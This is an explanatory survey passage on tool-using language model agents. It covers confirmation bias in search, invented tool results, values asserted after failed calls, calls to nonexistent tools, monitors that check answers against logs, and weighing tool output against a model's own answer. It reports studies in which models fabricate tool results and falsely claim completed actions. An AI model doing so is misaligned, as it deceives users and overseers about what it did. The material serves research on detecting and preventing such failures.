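### Longer searches through real documents

A collection of 25 documents, each one or two sentences long, is very different from the web. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents and hard questions that each require several documents to answer. They recorded a wrong answer that the model had given without searching, put it in the conversation as the model's own tentative guess, and then let the model search. This removes the user's opinion from the test, but the conversation still contains a guess.

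The share of final answers that repeated the guess rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia. Overall accuracy went from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, so the guess seems mostly to have replaced other wrong answers. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the guess had retrieved the page with the right answer. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the guess, eight had retrieved that page and three had opened it.

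A better ranking does not guarantee that the model reads the page. On about 25 questions per model, the researchers forced a page containing the answer to the top of the first results, but the models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly in the context raised accuracy over ordinary searching by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though the passage was already in its context.

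These experiments plant the wrong idea in the model. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a model fixes on a wrong idea on its own, using labelled records of ordinary searches by OpenAI's o3 under four search harnesses. In 6.7% to 9.7% of runs, o3 spent at least half its queries on a single wrong candidate. Vague queries that failed to narrow the search were much more common, at 34% to 59%. By this strict definition, confirmation bias is a minor cause of failed searches.

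A looser definition gives a much larger figure. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, traced each failed run to the point where it became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with obscure answers, about 78% of failures came from the exploration stage, before the model had found a reliable direction. On GAIA, where the next step is usually clearer, the figure was about 6%. In their method, the model proposes up to five hypotheses, searches each in a separate branch without access to the others, and compares the evidence before answering. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of that gain came from searching more than once, since running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer scored 58.3%, though the branches used fewer tool calls than five full searches.

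Early results can also influence later queries. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public research agent in pairs on 36 questions with evidence on both sides. Both runs in a pair began with the same query and pool of documents, but one saw supporting documents first and the other saw opposing ones. By the fourth search, 63.9% of pairs were issuing different queries and 75.0% had selected a different sequence of documents. After two documents, the average lean of the evidence differed between paired runs by 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1.

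They also tested a statistical correction that runs outside the agent. It predicts the lean of every document in the pool, then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to choose. The average error in the estimated lean fell from 0.57 to 0.23, but the predictions alone, which used nothing the agent had read, had an average error of 0.24. The method needs a complete list of the available documents and the probability that the agent will open each one, which a search of the open web does not provide.

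Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to allow for their narrow searches had limited effect, but a search engine or chatbot that returned broader results made them more willing to revise their beliefs. A harness could similarly broaden a model's results by running a neutral query alongside each one the model writes, so that the results no longer depend only on a name copied from the user. That would address Sol's kind of failure but not MiniMax's, which persisted after the right document was open.

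## Invented tool results

A model can choose the right query for its tool and still misreport the outcome. For example, the Bayes calculator should return 0.092 for the first medical test. A model might instead call a tool named "disease_risk" that the developer never supplied. It might write that the calculator gives 90% without running it, or call the calculator, receive an error message and report 90% as the result.

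A call to a nonexistent tool does little damage if the harness refuses it and tells the model so. But if the model claims a result without making a call, or after a call fails, the tool can't correct its bias. The 90% then comes from the same judgment that neglects base rates, while the user believes a calculator produced it. A careful user might check the same wrong answer if the model gave it without claiming to have used a tool.

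### Results without a call

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A run counted as containing an invented result if no tool had returned anything but the final answer still reported an action or result that only a tool could have supplied. The share of such runs ranged from 0% to 42.5% across the models.

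The table shows seven of the models. Each did 200 runs, except GPT-4o, which did 50.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Invented results, by rule | Invented results, by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
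| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule's rates are probably too low, because it missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged and rarely flagged a run that the judge had cleared. In all these runs, the harness was set to replace one input of the model's first call with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. This can't have caused the inventions, because they occurred in runs without a call, where there was no input to replace.

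The nine proprietary models completed 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same stretch of text. The harness did not make models stop after a request, so they kept generating text, including an answer based on a predicted result. Because the harness checked for a final answer first, it ended the run without executing the request.

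Both the model and the harness contributed to this failure. The model invented a result, and the harness accepted it when it could have cut the text off after the request. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano almost never invented results in the same harness. But the interface also affected behavior. Qwen2.5 14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram recommends using that format, stopping the model's text after each request, or rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted request.

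Invented results can easily get past a grader who sees only the answer. Simple text matching marked Gemini 2.0 Flash correct in 63.4% of runs with no replaced inputs. When Gurram checked the same runs against the calls and the values the tools should have returned, the figure was 5.6%. Three annotators who labelled 100 runs by comparing each answer with a short task description also missed inventions. Their majority label disagreed with Gurram's log-based check on 18 runs, and in eight of those the model had described a plausible result without running any tool.

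Invented tool results can also make a model look robust. A wrong input cannot affect the output of a tool call that never runs, so in an earlier analysis Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to "reject" 95% of the wrong inputs. A developer testing whether a bias correction survives faulty inputs should first confirm that the tool ran.

### Values asserted after a failed call

Models rarely invent results when their tools work. In ToolFailBench, where each executed call returned a clean value, the seven models shown earlier added invented details in at most 2% of tasks. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models with a tool that never returns anything usable.

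The 1,024 items ask for values that a model could not know without the tool, such as the balance of a numbered bank account in a fictional internal system. The harness forces a tool call and returns the same useless response however often the model retries. The main analysis uses Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 items where the tool's description covers the value requested. An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's response could not support, or if it declined for a false reason, such as claiming to lack access to account balances. Nearly all the dishonest answers stated an unsupported value.

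When the model was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the required field | OK | 14.0% |
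| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A time-out | Error | 0.0% |

Some of these responses were not strictly invented results. Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the unusable content, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", and did not report how many answers did this and how many made up a figure. A user would spot the garbled balance immediately but not a made-up balance of $4,182.30.

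The rates also apply only after a failure. If 5% of a calculator's calls fail without an error message, and the model invents a result in 14% of those cases, about 0.7% of all answers will contain an invented result. A developer needs to measure both how often the tool fails and how often the model then invents a result, since the model has many more chances to invent results with a search engine that often returns nothing useful than with a calculator that almost always works.

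In a more realistic setting, models sometimes gave false answers even after an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. The test harness could interfere with a tool call in nine ways, and each task had another route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the models gave the right answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

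| Model | False answer | Correct | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |

When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs still ended in a false answer, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no false answers after an explicit error. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that could not open one file could try another source and make a mistake there, and Kaynar and colleagues counted any wrong answer stated as fact. The 17.3% therefore includes some mistakes the models might have made even with working tools.

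Incomplete data led to the most false answers, at 38.3%. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows. The true total was $48,750. The model failed to detect that data was missing, but it did not make up a number.

To check that the returned content mattered, the researchers changed only what the tool returned at the same point in a task. False answers followed in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. A harness can therefore turn unusable results into errors before they reach the model. For example, a Bayes calculator should always return a number between 0 and 1, so the harness can replace anything else with a message that the calculation failed. Sethi and colleagues suggest this kind of conversion but did not test it.

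### Giving the model a way to report failure

An instruction to answer from the tool's result does not cover what a model should do when there is no result. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks (software kits for building harnesses), and none addressed this case.

In one experiment, an added instruction required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. It had to choose FAILED if the tool had returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

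The status line probably helps because it makes failure an acceptable response to a request that otherwise seems to require a number, and because it comes before the answer. A model that has just written FAILED is less likely to continue with a confident figure. Telling the model to check the result, without offering a way to report failure, worked less well. Dishonesty fell to 6.5% when the researchers added this instruction, and to 4.5% when they replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with it.

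Sethi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the named failure state, but their instruction also listed most of the failure types in the benchmark. They confirmed the result on kinds of internal system they had not used to choose the instruction, but not on new kinds of failure, so the instruction might help less when a tool fails in an unlisted way. The same text also helped less when added to the standard prompts of three frameworks, where dishonesty fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

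Every tool response in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result. If the tool is meant to correct a bias, a model that makes this mistake would rely on its own judgment instead. A developer can measure how often this happens by running the same instruction with a working tool and counting how often the model writes FAILED.

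Kaynar and colleagues tested a general instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It lowered false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% and hardly changed the share of correct answers. Most of the improvement came in cases where the tool returned an explicit error. When access to a file was denied, false answers fell from 15% to 6%. When the data was incomplete, they went from 38% to 40%, since an instruction to be honest cannot help a model that has not noticed a problem.

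### Checking answers with a second model

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with checks in ordinary code. Once an error appeared, the stronger model reviewed each step and could prompt the first model to change course. The monitor also ran before a final answer went out.

1. Code extracted the main values in the answer and looked for them in the tool outputs. If none appeared there, the monitor sent the answer back.
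2. If the answer contained no value to check, the monitor asked the first model to restate its result.
3. If the task called for a total, average or count, code recalculated it from the rows that the tools had returned. This check came before any rejection under step 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. The stronger model checked only whether the answer addressed the original question.

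The first model could revise a rejected answer once. With the monitor, false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. The benefit was uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6.9 points fewer false answers but also 5.7 points fewer correct ones. The stronger model may have helped the weaker one find other approaches, as well as catching false answers.

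An early version of the monitor asked the stronger model whether an answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. The monitor had no independent way to know the right answer, so it was replacing one model's judgment with another's. Searching the log for a value avoids that problem.

When data was incomplete, the monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because no error had appeared. A total calculated from half the rows also passes the recalculation, because the recalculation uses the same half. Step 1 rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the log, so an answer that mixes real and invented figures can pass.

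### Calls to tools that do not exist

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether training models to reason makes them more likely to invent tools. They wrote two questions for each of 296 tools. One named the tool, but the model was given no tools. The other described a task that required the tool, but the model was given only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that the necessary tool was missing. A judge model counted cases in which the tested model invented a tool or its output, or misused the irrelevant tool.

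They then trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning to use tools, once with a written reasoning step before each action and once without. The score for tool use is the average reward on a separate set of tasks.

| Model | Error rate with no tools | Error rate with an irrelevant tool | Score for tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
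| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is the factor most closely linked to the increase. The model trained to reason also learned to use tools much better, so its errors could reflect a stronger habit of calling them. However, training the same model on maths problems without tools also increased its errors on these questions, which counts against that explanation.

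Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models, without further training, had smaller effects. With no tools, the error rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B.

Later work on failed tools suggests the opposite. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their four models from writing out their reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Reasoning may help a model notice that a result looks wrong, but it may also lead the model to carry out a plan for which it has no tool. Neither paper tested the same models with both failed and missing tools, so they don't show whether reasoning makes models more or less honest about tools in general.

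The errors were hard to remove by training. Yin and colleagues trained the model that had the reasoning step to prefer honest admissions over invented calls. This cut its error rate when it had no tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, but also lowered its tool-use score from 0.45 to 0.34. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered the error rate only to 87.5%.

Changing the harness is a better remedy. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. When the models wrote their requests as unrestricted text, 34 of 600 attempts called a tool that did not exist. When the interface restricted requests to a list of tools and their permitted inputs, only 3 of 600 did, all from two small open models. Larger models were not reliably better with unrestricted text. Llama 3.1's error rate, which counts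 every kind of invalid call, including wrong inputs to real tools, was 55% at 8 billion parameters and 57% at 70 billion.

Iyer proposes looking up every requested tool in the list of available tools before running anything, and then checking the inputs. Checking only the inputs is not enough, because a nonexistent tool has no specification to compare them with, and a lenient program may let the call through. Guessing the intended tool is risky because the harness may run a real tool that the model did not call.

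Combining tools from several servers in one harness creates a further problem, because two servers can offer different tools under the same name. In a test with such a combined list, Iyer recorded 154 faulty calls. Of these, 40 named a tool that no server offered, and the rest used a name that appeared on more than one server. The log should therefore record which server answered as well as the tool's name.

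### What the laboratories report

Some system cards, which are AI companies' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, cover false statements about tools. OpenAI tracks lying about tools as one kind of misconduct. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and measured how often the final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra.

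A second test used coding tasks chosen to make a model likely to misreport its work. It counted false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks and work still in progress. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. These ratios show an improvement between models, but they don't measure how common the behaviour is in normal use. OpenAI also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to prevent this behaviour.

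*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar improvement on prompts that call for an ability the model lacks. Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often invented a tool call and its result, as if a command or database query had run. Mythos Preview more often stated that it did not have the tool and offered an alternative.

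### Matching the answer to the log

Each fault leaves a different sign in the harness's log, provided that the harness records every request, whether it ran, and the exact response.

| Fault | Sign in the log | What the harness can do | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a nonexistent tool | The requested name is not on the list of tools | Check the name and inputs before running the call | A valid call to the wrong tool |
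| Result without a call | The answer cites a result, but no call ran | Reject the answer and run any pending request | An invented figure that the answer does not attribute to a tool |
| Value after a failed call | The call returned an error or nothing usable | Require a status line and search the tool outputs for the value | An invented figure that happens to match an unrelated number |

The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested makes failed calls easier to find. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the responses marked FAILED were honest, whereas 46% to 49% of those that omitted the line asserted an unsupported value. The harness can therefore treat a missing line as a warning. It should still compare the line with the log, because the model writes both the line and the answer. Results that need stronger proof could use signed receipts, which Basu proposed and Gurram cites. These receipts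 let a program detect references to tool calls that never ran.

A check that searches for values has to allow for percentages and rounding, and ignore numbers that are not results. The Bayes calculator returns 0.092, for example, but a model reporting that result honestly might write 9.2% or "about 9%". Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if any number in it was missing from the tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 62 answers, but the same model without the monitor had been wrong on only 24% of those tasks, less than half its overall error rate. One reason was that the monitor treated list numbers and parts of dates as claims.

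Withholding answers always reduces the number of wrong ones, which can make a poor check look useful. The whole monitor, which also withheld answers after repeated tool errors, cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8% by refusing to answer a third of them. Refusing the same number at random would have cut it to 37.1%. When Gurram rescored the runs by checking the calls and values, the monitor caught fewer wrong answers than random refusal would have.

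## How much weight a tool result deserves

A tool result can be wrong even when the model reports it exactly as it appears in the log. A search may return an outdated page, or a calculator may work from a wrong input. If the model's closed-book answer differs from the result, the model must choose between them. Averaging the two answers rarely helps. If the Bayes calculator returns 9% and the model's own estimate is 90%, the average of about 50% is wrong whichever source is right.

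### The odds when tool and model disagree

Let t be the share of questions on which the tool's result is correct, and m the share on which the model's closed-book answer is correct. Suppose that each question has one right answer and that the errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail where the model fails. Two right answers always agree. If two wrong answers never coincide, every disagreement falls into one of three groups:

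- only the tool is right, with weight t(1 − m)
- only the model is right, with weight m(1 − t)
- both are wrong, with weight (1 − t)(1 − m)

The weights add up to 1 − tm, the share of all questions on which the two disagree. Dividing each weight by that total gives the probability of the corresponding case when they disagree.

| Who is right | Weight if t = 0.95, m = 0.80 | Share of disagreements | Weight if t = 0.70, m = 0.90 | Share of disagreements |
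|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool | 0.19 | 79% | 0.07 | 19% |
| Only the model | 0.04 | 17% | 0.27 | 73% |
| Neither | 0.01 | 4% | 0.03 | 8% |

When a model and the 95% tool disagree, the model should usually adopt the tool's result, although this replaces a right answer with a wrong one about one time in six. A model that is right 90% of the time should usually keep its own answer when the 70% tool disagrees, even though that tool is right on most questions.

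The more likely answer is not always worth giving. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of 2q − 1, so the model should give it only if q is above one half. If tool and model are each right 80% of the time, each is right in 44% of their disagreements and neither is right in the other 11%, so the model should give no answer when they disagree. If a wrong answer instead scores −4, the threshold rises to 80%, and even the 95% tool in the table falls just short of that when it disagrees with the model.

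### When tool and model make the same mistakes

The errors of a tool and a model are rarely exactly independent. Suppose that the tool, which is 95% accurate, fails only on questions that the 80% accurate model also gets wrong. Then only the tool is right on 15% of questions, and both are wrong on 5%. If their wrong answers differ, neither is right in 25% of disagreements, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If their wrong answers are the same, the tool is right in every disagreement, but about 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

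Shared errors do not change which source is more likely to be right, because the share of questions that only the tool gets right, minus the share that only the model gets right, always equals t − m. They do affect how often both are wrong and whether agreement between them is reassuring.

In practice, a model's errors with and without tools can overlap heavily. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer benchmark questions once from memory alone and once with tools alone. Among the GPT-4o items they classified, the tool-based answer was right on 83% and the memory-based answer on 79%. If the errors were independent, both answers would have been wrong on about 4% of items, but both were wrong on 14%, usually with the same wrong answer. Some overlap is expected because the same model wrote the tool requests and read the results.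 Some benchmarks were also multiple-choice, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

Their results also show that t depends on the model using the tool. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the tool-based answer was right in only 7% of the cases where it disagreed with the memory-based answer, which was right in 44%. A developer therefore can't take t from a tool's specification. Even a perfect calculator has a t of about 0.70 if the model gives it wrong inputs in 30% of calls.

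Errors are also likely to overlap when the tool is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if both were accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

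When a tool is meant to correct a model's bias, the most damaging shared errors are those that make the tool's result agree with the model's estimate. If a model neglects the base rate both in its estimate and in the inputs it gives a calculator, the result will seem to confirm the estimate.

### Accuracy on the item at hand

A model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular question. A model that is right 80% of the time overall may be almost certain to know a capital city and unlikely to know the founder of an obscure company. Suppose it uses a tool that is right 95% of the time. On questions where the model is right 99% of the time, its answer is correct in 83% of disagreements with the tool. Where the model is right only 40% of the time, the tool is correct in 92% of them. If the model used its 80% average for both kinds of question, it would follow the tool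 every time.

Pham Van and Tran combine average and item-level information with Bayes' rule. They study conflicts between a model's memory and text retrieved for it, which plays the same role as a search result. In terms of a tool, their rule is:

odds that the tool is right rather than the model = prior odds × P(evidence | tool right) / P(evidence | model right)

The prior odds reflect how often each source is right when the two disagree, in the setting where the system is used. The evidence is anything specific to the question. With the 95% tool and the 80% model, the prior odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the tool. Suppose the model gives the same closed-book answer ten times in a row, and that it does so eight times as often when it is right as when the tool is right. The odds then become 19 to 32, in favour of the model.

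So no fixed rule is best everywhere. Pham Van and Tran showed this by changing only the facts supplied with each question. They scored each method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that mostly followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that relied first on the model's memory lost little when the facts were wrong, but scored only 40 and 1 when they were right.

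The size of a disagreement between a model and a supplied text does not show which is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes a model harder towards the text the more the text changes its predictions. In tests where the text contained wrong facts, AdaCAD pushed Llama 3.1 8B almost equally hard on average whether the model's closed-book answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer without the text, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time when it read the text normally.

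Pham Van and Tran's own method asks the model six times for notes on what it knows about the supplied facts, and treats recurring notes as more reliable. A trained classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The developer then states what share of the supplied texts should be correct, and the method adjusts the probabilities to match. For example, raising that share from 25% to 75% makes the odds of every answer taken from the text nine times as high, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right rises to 86%.

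The method scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. It did worse where the model knew little. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, most of which the model got wrong by itself, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, while ordinary reading scored 11.4. Its probabilities were also too high on a new set of documents, averaging 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. In addition, developers usually don't know the share of correct texts, and that share may change.

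### A test that fixes which source is right

When a model and its tool disagree in ordinary use, it is usually unclear which was right, so counting how often the model follows the tool cannot separate good judgment from blind deference. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with 542 factual questions, mostly about people, dates and places.

1. The model answers without a tool and has to give its best guess. The researchers check this closed-book answer against the verified one.
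2. They show the model the same question with a completed tool call. The call returns the right answer, a plausible wrong answer or an error message. In a further condition it returns nothing.
3. The model answers again, using the output "together with your judgment". It cannot make another call.

In the closed-book run, a model correctly answered that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model changed its answer to Stevenson.

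The four instruction-tuned models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept a correct answer when the tool's was wrong in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their own answer was wrong and the tool's was correct, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0%. A fifth model, a version of Llama without instruction tuning, gave too few usable answers under some wordings for a full comparison.

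The models also changed their answers without disclosing it. Two annotators read 120 replies given after a wrong tool result and found none that mentioned a conflict with the model's own knowledge. In a separate exercise, annotators generally preferred replies that disclosed such a conflict. Disclosure would help a user even when the model is right to follow the tool.

The low retention rates are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they seem. Under a given prompt wording, the models' closed-book answers were right on 67 to 162 of the 542 questions, or 12% to 30%. When a model with a 30% chance of being right disagrees with a tool that is right 95% of the time, the tool is right in 93% of cases. Many of the models' right answers were also guesses they were forced to make. When a pilot test let Qwen2.5 7B say it did not know, it declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. Unless such a model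 can identify which of its answers are reliable, it should nearly always follow a tool it has reason to trust. Half of the factual results in MemToC were wrong, but the model had no way to infer that error rate.

Some models may contain part of the information they need to choose between their own answer and a tool's. In a small follow-up, Varlamov and colleagues read out which words the hidden states of three models favoured just before the final answer. In Llama and Gemma, the model's own right answer was usually at or near the top, even when the model went on to write the tool's wrong one. In Qwen, it was far from the top. A high rank does not show how confident the model was, so this is only a hint that Llama and Gemma could have chosen better.

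Comparisons with an ideal Bayesian reasoner give more direct evidence that models can overweight outside information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, although they also tended to stick with their earlier answer when they could see it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that agents choosing experiments overreacted to new data. A rational reasoner's current belief should not predict how that belief will change next, but these agents tended to swing back from whatever they had believed before. People in advice experiments usually err the other way, giving too much weight to their own estimates.

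A larger model improved on only some of these measures. In one run, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B kept a right answer in 21% of cases and followed a right tool result in 96%, but it declined to answer after only 44% of tool errors, compared with 74% to 99% for the smaller models. Newer and stronger models can be deferential too. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that four frontier models adopted plausible but wrong search results about half the time.

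### Prompts that ask the model to weigh the result

Varlamov and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions after the tool's output. One warned that tool outputs may be wrong or out of date. Another told the model to trust its own knowledge if it was confident, and otherwise to follow the tool. The third told it to report any conflict between the two, and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it could not tell which was right. The table shows two of the models under one wording of the main prompt.

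| Model | Added instruction | Kept a right answer | Followed a right result | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 9.3% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warning | 21.0% | 75.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trust confident knowledge | 50.6% | 79.4% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Report conflict or decline | 12.3% | 23.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 4.8% | 80.2% | 100.0% |
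| Gemma 2 9B | Warning | 17.7% | 80.2% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trust confident knowledge | 25.0% | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Report conflict or decline | 21.0% | 58.4% | 97.0% |

Telling Llama to trust confident knowledge may do more harm than good, even though Llama gained 41 points on one measure and lost only 8 on the other. Its closed-book answers were right on about 30% of the questions, so a tool that is right 95% of the time would be right when Llama is wrong far more often than the reverse. By the weighting rule, the instruction would save about 6 right answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 56. On these figures, it would help only if the tool were right less than about 68% of the time. The instruction didn't lower Gemma's score on correct results, so it would help Gemma with any fallible tool, except that Gemma also declined less often after errors.

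Yang and colleagues had better results with instructions to verify. With these instructions, 14 models adopted fewer wrong results from web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, and they largely kept their accuracy when the results were right. One likely reason is that these agents could gather more evidence, for example by searching again, whereas the models in MemToC had to choose at once. Labelling a search result as having low reliability also helped somewhat. The label supplies the prior that the weighting rule needs, if whoever writes it knows how reliable the tool is.

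### Training a model to choose between sources

Fine-tuning can teach the choice more directly. Varlamov and colleagues trained each model to give the verified answer whether the tool result was right or wrong. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the right answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer the right answer to a wrong one. They tested each model on questions unrelated to its training questions. The table shows the effect of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over three prompt wordings.

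| Model | Kept a right answer | Followed a right result | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 31.6% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% → 26.9% | 86.3% → 91.8% | 99.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 97.7% | 80.6% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% → 53.4% | 86.0% → 57.9% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

Training can change which questions a model answers correctly on its own, so the researchers also compared matched questions. On these, Gemma kept its right answers 17.0 points more often and followed correct tool results 5.6 points more often, which suggests that it had learned to tell correct results from wrong ones. Llama kept its right answers 14.3 points more often, with no detectable drop in how often it followed correct results. Qwen deferred to the tool more, whether the tool was right or wrong.

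Mistral gained the most in retention, 41.8 points, but followed right results 27.6 points less often. It had mainly learned to rely less on the tool. Even at a closed-book accuracy of 30%, the highest in the test, this change would improve overall accuracy only if the tool were right less than about 40% of the time. This version of Mistral would have ranked first on a benchmark that measured only resistance to wrong results.

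DPO had smaller effects but succeeded and failed on the same models. Retention rose by 5.8 points for Llama and 9.3 for Gemma without a detectable loss in following right results. Mistral's retention rose by 6.0 points, but its rate of following right results fell by 4.5. Qwen did not change significantly. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, and only Gemma with supervised fine-tuning met the researchers' standard under all three versions.

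As a side effect, both prompting and training made models less likely to decline after a tool error or on a question they could not answer, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method. The trained models may have declined less because every training example rewarded a right answer and none rewarded declining. Declining less often can help when the tool fails and the model knows the answer, but these models were wrong on most questions without the tool, so an answer after an error was usually a guess.

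Other training methods leave similar gaps. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) sets three goals for reinforcement learning: answering correctly from memory when there is no retrieved text, using the text when it is right, and returning to memory when the text is misleading. None of these goals covers the case where both sources are wrong. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on conflicts can also cause a model to give empty answers or incomplete names. A test that checks only which source the model chose would miss these errors.

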